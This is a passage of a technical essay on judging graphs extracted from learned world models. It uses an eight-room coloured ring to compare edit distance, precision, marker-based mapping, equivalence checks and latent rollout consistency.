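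The version that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested has 512 continuous numbers and a categorical part with 1,024 numbers, which represent 32 variables with 32 classes each. These variables allow 32³², or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, combinations. Most will never occur, but a list of the ones that do is unlikely to be a useful graph.

First, the same room can produce many combinations. The model draws each class at random and always spreads 1% of the probability evenly over all the classes, so no class can have a probability above about 0.9903. Even if all 32 variables reach that limit, the chance that they all take their most likely class is 0.9903³², or about 73%. In the record of 16,000 steps on the ring, the agent visits each room about 2,000 times. More than 500 of those visits would produce some other combination, so an analyst who gave each combination a node would split every room into hundreds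 of nodes.

Second, different rooms can share a combination of categorical values. The categorical variables might encode only the colour green, while the continuous vector records whether the agent is in room 3 or room 7. The decoder receives both parts, so the model could still predict correctly. An analyst would then have to extract the rooms from the continuous vector and would face the earlier problems with coordinates and clusters. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider treated the whole state as continuous in their analysis, using the class probabilities rather than the sampled classes.

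### Whether the graph describes the model of interest

A discrete model may provide an excellent graph of its own states, but people often want to understand an existing continuous model. Retraining that model with a bottleneck changes what they wanted to inspect.

The results of Dedieu and colleagues support this objection. Their ordinary transformer predicted 99.00% of next observations correctly, almost the same as the one-step and three-step bottleneck models, but those two models had very different graphs. Accuracy therefore can't show which graph, if either, describes the ordinary transformer. The three-step model also had a different training objective, which explicitly rewarded it for separating places that a model doesn't need to separate to predict one step ahead.

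The objection matters less to someone who can still choose the model. An engineer building a robot that needs a map can use the discrete model, and can then inspect the system the robot runs on. Clone graphs have an advantage here because they use the map itself to make predictions.

Even a clone graph's published map can differ from the model. For the two overlapping rooms, the map drawn from the most probable path had no false edges, but when the map included every transition with a probability above 1%, only 16% of its edges were real. Nikzad and colleagues regard the other edges as noise because the agent never follows those routes. That is a good reason to leave them out of a floor plan, but they are still in the transition table and can affect the model's predictions, so a complete description of the model would have to include them.

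A discrete model can at least provide a candidate graph for an existing continuous model. If the discrete model assigns two histories to the same node, an analyst can check whether the continuous model predicts the same futures after both. Any clear difference between the predictions is evidence against the graph as a description of the continuous model.

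## Judging an extracted graph when observations look alike

So far the floor plan has served as the correct answer for the eight-room ring, which was fair because no two of its rooms have the same futures. But a floor plan can contain distinctions that no agent could discover when places look alike, and a graph that omits them may still be as good as the data allow.

### Repainting one room

If someone repaints room 1 from yellow to blue, the colours clockwise from room 1 become blue, red, green, red, blue, red, green, red. A smaller building has four rooms in a circle, coloured blue, red, green and red. If one agent starts in room 1 of the large building, another starts in the blue room of the small one, and both make the same moves, they see the same colour at every step, because the large building's colours repeat every four rooms. Even a record of a billion moves would be equally probable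 in both buildings. Rings of 12 or 16 rooms that repeat the pattern would fit the record too.

An analyst could now compare an extracted graph with any of three references:

- The *designer's graph* is the plan from which someone built the environment. Here it has eight nodes and 16 directed edges.
- The minimal graph has four nodes and eight edges. It is the ring folded in half, which was wrong as long as room 1 was yellow.
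- The *model's graph* groups the model's latent states by the futures that the model itself predicts. For a perfect model that knows where it is, this is the minimal graph. But a poorly trained model might have learned only that red alternates with the other two colours, and give blue and green a probability of one half each after any move from a red room. Its graph has three nodes, one for each colour.

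A graph can therefore be true of the world in two senses, by predicting the colours correctly or by representing every room. Four rooms are enough to predict the colours, but a courier with a parcel for room 1 needs all eight and must use information other than the colours to tell them apart.

### Edit distance can rank graphs the wrong way round

The *graph edit distance* between two graphs is the smallest total cost of changes that turn one into the other. With unit costs, adding or deleting a node or a directed edge costs 1, and so does changing a label. One normalised form divides this by the cost of deleting one graph completely and building the other from nothing:

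*normalised distance = edit distance / (nodes and edges of both graphs)*

It is 0 for identical graphs and 1 if nothing can stay.

The four-room graph has 12 nodes and edges in total, and the eight-room plan has 24. To turn the small ring into the large one, we delete the two edges that close it, add four rooms and add ten edges. That makes 16 changes, which we divide by the 36 nodes and edges in the two graphs combined to get 0.44.

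If we merge rooms 3 and 7 in the original ring, where room 1 is yellow, the resulting graph has seven nodes and still has 16 edges, for a total of 23 parts. To repair it, we add one node, delete room 7's four edges and attach four new ones to the new node. That makes nine changes, and dividing by the 47 parts in the two graphs together gives 0.19.

By this measure the merged graph looks much better than the four-room graph, although the merged graph contains false routes and the four-room graph predicts every colour on the repainted ring. The *precision* measure used by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues has the same problem. They match each node of a recovered graph to the true node where the agent most often is when the graph places it at that recovered node. Precision is the share of steps on which the match is correct.

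| Graph | Building | Normalised edit distance | Precision | Colours predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | repainted ring | 0.44 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Rooms 3 and 7 merged | original ring | 0.19 | 0.88 | 94% |

The last column is for a long random walk, after the agent has found out where it is. The merged graph can mispredict when the agent leaves the merged node and next sees yellow or blue, because it gives each a probability of one half. This happens on one step in eight, so a guess between the two is wrong on one step in 16.

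Using the minimal graph as the reference corrects the first row, since the four-room graph then has a distance of 0. It doesn't help with the second row, because the original ring is already minimal. The analyst should also minimise the extracted graph before comparing, because an eight-node graph of the repainted ring would have a distance of 0.44 from the minimal graph despite predicting perfectly.

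Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues count all graphs that produce the same future observations as equally good answers. They describe two ways such graphs arise: renaming the nodes, and splitting a node into clones with the same incoming and outgoing edges. This description does not cover the repainted ring. No two of its rooms have the same neighbours, so no pair counts as clones of one node, and reaching the four-room graph requires merging all four pairs at the same time. Precision is unaffected by harmless splits, as they intended, but it still gives the four-room graph a score of only 50%.

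Dedieu and colleagues need the true floor plan to compute the edit distances they report, and Vafa and colleagues need the true automaton to compute their compression and distinction scores. An analyst without either needs to know how much of the graph the observations could have revealed.

### Mapping with and without a marker

Roboticists studied this question in the 1980s and 1990s. In *Robotic exploration as graph construction* (1991), Dudek, Jenkin and colleagues considered a robot that has no compass and can't measure distance. It can follow a passage, recognise that it has reached a junction and number the exits relative to the one it came in by. They showed that such a robot can't, in general, map its surroundings. A later paper by Dudek, Jenkin and colleagues, *Map validation and robot self-location in a graph-like world*, illustrates the difficulty with graphs in which every junction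 has the same number of exits. All the junctions look identical, so the robot can't tell one such graph from another.

One marker that the robot can drop and pick up again is enough to solve the problem. The method repeats these steps until no unexplored passages are left:

1. Take an unexplored passage and drop the marker at the far end.
2. Go back and visit every junction already on the map, looking for the marker.
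3. If the marker turns up, the passage leads to a known junction. Use the marker again to find out which of that junction's exits it is.
4. If it doesn't, add a new junction and its exits to the map.

With *N* junctions and *M* passages, the number of moves grows at most in proportion to *MN*. For a ring of eight rooms, the formula gives an upper bound of 284 moves to finish the map. An agent that can already tell clockwise from counterclockwise needs far fewer. It leaves the marker in room 1 and walks clockwise until it sees the marker again, which takes eight moves in the large building and four in the small one. Like the yellow paint, the marker makes room 1 look different from room 5.

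Dudek and colleagues also use a marker to check an existing map, given the robot's starting position. To check the four-room map of the repainted ring, for example, the robot leaves the marker in room 1 and walks clockwise through rooms 2, 3 and 4. According to the map, the next move leads back to the marker, but the robot arrives in room 5 and finds no marker. This tests the map against the designer's graph, but it requires access to the environment. An analyst who has only recorded walks can't add a marker to them afterwards.

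Without a marker, prior knowledge can help. According to *Simple Agents Learn to Find Their Way* (2012), an agent that knows an upper limit on the number of nodes can always construct the *minimum base graph*, a close relative of the minimal graph. On the repainted ring, it would find the ring of four. If it also knew that there were exactly eight rooms and that each counterclockwise move undid a clockwise one, only the ring of eight would fit. But the same paper cites a result that, in the worst case, an agent needs on the order of *m* log *n* bits of initial knowledge to map an undirected graph of *n* nodes and *m* edges. A list of the edges takes about as many bits, so the agent would almost have to know the map in advance.

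### Learning from walks alone

The theorems described earlier, which identify hidden Markov models up to relabelling, don't cover even the original ring. None of them could guarantee recovering the repainted ring's eight rooms, because a model with four states fits just as well. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues point to a more favourable result for models with many more states than observations. Learning such models has good properties if each state leads to few others and short cycles are improbable. The ring meets the first condition but not the second, because a random walk returns to its starting room after two moves half the time.

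The paper's own contribution is eFeX, a method for choosing the moves. It fits a clone-structured graph to the record so far, finds the most likely path through it and counts how often each action led from each node to each other node. It then looks for actions, including ones several moves away, that should reduce uncertainty about the transition probabilities.

The method distinguishes ignorance of the probabilities from randomness in the outcome. Suppose an action has two possible destinations, and the agent starts with no opinion about their probabilities. By the method's formula, the first try has an expected information gain of 0.19. After 100 tries that led 50 times to each destination, another try has an expected gain of only 0.005. Its outcome is still as unpredictable as a coin toss, so an agent that valued surprise for its own sake would keep repeating the action.

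In simulated grids and mazes with one distinct observation for every ten nodes, eFeX reached almost perfect precision. A random walk was much slower and made hardly any progress in the harder layouts. In a maze where bumping into the outer boundary sometimes sent the agent back to its starting point, the number of steps needed grew exponentially with maze size for the random walk and close to linearly for eFeX.

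These results are experimental. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues don't prove that the procedure finds the right graph, and on the repainted ring no choice of moves can help. The formula for information gain is exact when the agent knows which node it is at, but with aliased observations the method relies on its best guess of the path. The researchers also gave each observation twice the true average number of clones, which someone mapping an unknown building wouldn't know, though they report that the results are not very sensitive to such choices.

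### Whether a graph and a network agree

Even with the complete network and the ability to run it on any input, an analyst has no general way to check whether a graph is equivalent to the model. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network and every probabilistic automaton, whether the two give the same probability to all strings. The proof covers networks that use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and calculate with exact fractions.

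The proof uses the fact that such a network can run any computer program. For any program, we can build a network that runs it internally and has one unit that stays at zero until the program stops. While that unit is zero, the network ends its string with probability one half at each step. A one-state automaton can do this at every step. The network and the automaton give every string the same probability exactly when the program runs forever, and Turing showed that no algorithm can decide whether a program runs forever for all programs.

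The comparison becomes possible if it is restricted to strings below a given length, but it can take exponential time. Another option is to test only whether any string's probability differs by more than some tolerance *c*. An algorithm can do this if the probabilities of all finite strings add up to 1 in both models. It checks strings until their total probability is at least 1 − *c* in each model. No remaining string can then have a probability above *c* in either model, so none can differ by more than *c*. The guarantee is weak for long walks. After 20 symbols with a probability of one half each, every string has a probability below one in a million, so two models could disagree completely about what comes next without exceeding a tolerance of one in a million.

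Even this approximate question is NP-hard when length is limited, so no known method is fast in all cases. Marzouk and de la Higuera note that the result extends to LSTMs and to networks with finite precision. But the network in their proof has only two units and no memory, and all the difficulty comes from an automaton in which one symbol can lead to many states. The ring and most of the graphs discussed here are deterministic, so this result doesn't show that checking them is hard.

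Extraction may still succeed on a particular trained network. Real networks also have finite precision, so a recurrent network whose latent state consists of 256 numbers of 32 bits each has at most 2⁸¹⁹² latent states and is technically a finite automaton. That is far too many states to check exhaustively, so the analyst has to sample walks. One walk on which the graph and the network clearly disagree shows that the graph is not an exact description, but some doubt remains however many walks they agree on.

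### Four tests that need no true graph

The simplest test is to use the graph to predict walks that weren't used to build it. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues use the *expected log-likelihood*, the average log-probability the graph assigns to the observations on long random walks. An agent can estimate it by walking around, without knowing its true position. No graph scores higher than the true one, and every graph that predicts the same futures scores equally well, so the test measures how well a graph matches the minimal graph's predictions. It can't detect a harmless split or distinguish four rooms from eight on the repainted ring.

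A wrong graph can also pass because the test is too lenient. The merged graph would pass if the threshold were 90% accuracy. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered an automaton if it allows exactly the legal next tokens after every possible history, but their Connect Four example shows that nearly exact prediction does not guarantee this. The choice of test walks matters too. If they all go clockwise, a graph can predict them perfectly even if every counterclockwise edge is wrong.

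The analyst can run the same test against the network's predictions instead of the real colours. The result is then evidence about the model's graph, and an extracted graph scores lower if it predicts the right colour where the network predicts the wrong one.

A second test is to carry out plans. The merged graph has 30 possible journeys between its six unmerged rooms. If a planner chooses at random among equally short routes, an average of 11 of these journeys, or 37%, end in the wrong room. Judging success by colour would miss eight of those 11 failures, because the agent sees exactly the colours it expected from the plan. For instance, on the false route from room 2 to room 6, the agent expects green and then red, and it sees them in that order but ends up back in room 2.

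Judging success by position exposes them, but it requires someone who knows the position, and it tests for the designer's graph. The four-room graph also does badly by that standard. On the repainted ring, it brings the agent to the intended room on average in only three of every seven journeys, although the agent always ends in a room with the same futures. Dedieu and colleagues knew the positions because they had built the simulated rooms. They explain that an ordinary transformer, which has only observations, can't distinguish an imagined walk that reaches its target from one that reaches another place that looks the same.

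Plans also test only the edges they use. An agent can complete every journey with a graph that has missing edges by taking detours, so Dedieu and colleagues also compared the length of each route with that of the shortest route. Letting the agent replan after every observation also makes the test easier to pass, since it can recover from a false edge before the journey ends.

Some researchers look instead for agreement between training runs that differ only in their random seeds. This doesn't directly compare the graph with any of the three references. Agreement makes it less likely that a feature of the graph is an accident of one run, but all the runs can share a bias. Training networks to predict only the next colour favours merging rooms 3 and 7 in every run, and k-means with seven clusters returns seven groups for every network. When the graphs differ, each may still describe its own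 network accurately. The comparison should at least ignore node names and use minimised graphs, because otherwise differences in naming and harmless splits will look like disagreement.

The remaining test is to change a latent state and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the graph implies. On the original ring, an analyst could stop the network in room 3, change its latent state to one for room 7 and have it predict the colour two clockwise moves ahead. If the graph describes the network correctly, the prediction should change from blue to yellow. The result is evidence about the model's graph, and this is the only one of the four tests that changes the latent states directly.

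A test that replaces the latent state is also easy to run in a way that proves nothing about the graph. In a recurrent network, the latent state is the whole memory. If the analyst replaces all of it with a vector recorded in room 7, the network must continue as it would have from room 7, whether or not anyone has grouped its states correctly. The result is informative only if the analyst changes just the part that supposedly codes the room, such as the difference between two cluster averages. A transformer can still attend to the original history, so its behaviour may not follow the change even when the analyst has identified the room code correctly.

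A graph with 16 nodes, two for each room, would pass this test whenever the swapped states belong to different rooms. To find the redundant nodes, the analyst has to swap the two states for the same room and check that nothing changes. A graph that is wrong about the building can also pass if the network is wrong in the same way.

### Latent rollout consistency

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measure the gap between inferred and predicted latent states with *latent rollout consistency*, or LRC. Write *z* for the latent state that the model infers from the real observations *H* steps into an episode, and *ẑ* for the one it predicts from the start using only the recorded actions. Summed over many episodes,

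*LRC(H) = 1 − Σ‖z − ẑ‖² / Σ‖z − z̄‖²*

where *z̄* is the average of the inferred states at that step. A score of 100% means exact prediction, 0 means no better than always predicting the average, and the score can be negative.

The experiments tested three kinds of model. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and to earn rewards. TD-MPC2 also learns from rewards but doesn't reconstruct observations. LeWM learns only to predict its own next latent state, with a separate planner added afterwards. The three tasks were to swing up a pendulum, to swing up and balance a pole on a moving cart, and to touch a target with a two-jointed arm. Each score came from 1,000 episodes of partly random actions, and the main comparison averaged scores over four training runs.

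Results for the cart and pole show how far reward and consistency can diverge. The image-based versions below also received the true velocities, but only up to the start of each prediction.

| Model | Input | LRC after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | true state | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | single images and velocities | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM | true state | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM | single images and velocities | 94.4% | 195 |

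TD-MPC2 earned almost the same reward when its long predictions were useless as when they were good. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that training on rewards allows shortcuts specific to the task, or that the parts of the model that choose actions make up for its poor dynamics. LeWM, by contrast, predicted well but earned little reward. They point out that swinging up the pole takes longer than 30 steps, so accurate predictions over 30 steps aren't enough to plan the whole movement.

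A model can get a high score by leaving information out of its latent states, which makes them easier to predict. For example, the latent state of a network on the ring might record only whether the current room is red. Red rooms alternate with the others, so the network can predict this state perfectly any number of moves ahead and gets an LRC of 100%, although it can't distinguish yellow from blue. (If the latent state never changed, the formula would divide by zero.) For this reason, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also train decoders to recover the true state from the latent one. This again requires known labels and has the other limits of probes, and they note that good decoding doesn't guarantee that every state has its own vector.

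A low LRC score doesn't necessarily mean bad dynamics, either. In a control experiment, a planner had the exact rules of the cart and pole but a noisy reading of the current state. LRC fell sharply, while decoding stayed accurate and reward could remain high.

The score also depends on how the latent coordinates are scaled. Suppose two coordinates have equal variance, and the model predicts the first perfectly and the second no better than guessing its average. The LRC is then 50%. Stretching the first coordinate by a factor of four multiplies its variance by 16 and raises the LRC to 94%, although the model's predictions of observations haven't changed.

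All three tasks have continuous states, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider leave open whether their results extend to discrete or partially observable environments. DreamerV3's predictions involve chance, so they averaged 500 of them before comparing. That step doesn't carry over to a graph, because the average of the vectors for rooms 3 and 7 might not correspond to any room.

A discrete version could follow the graph's edges for *H* moves and count how often it reaches the node that the extraction map assigns after the real observations. This would avoid the problem with stretching, because it compares nodes rather than distances, but collapse would still be a problem because the folded graph of the original ring would still get a perfect score.
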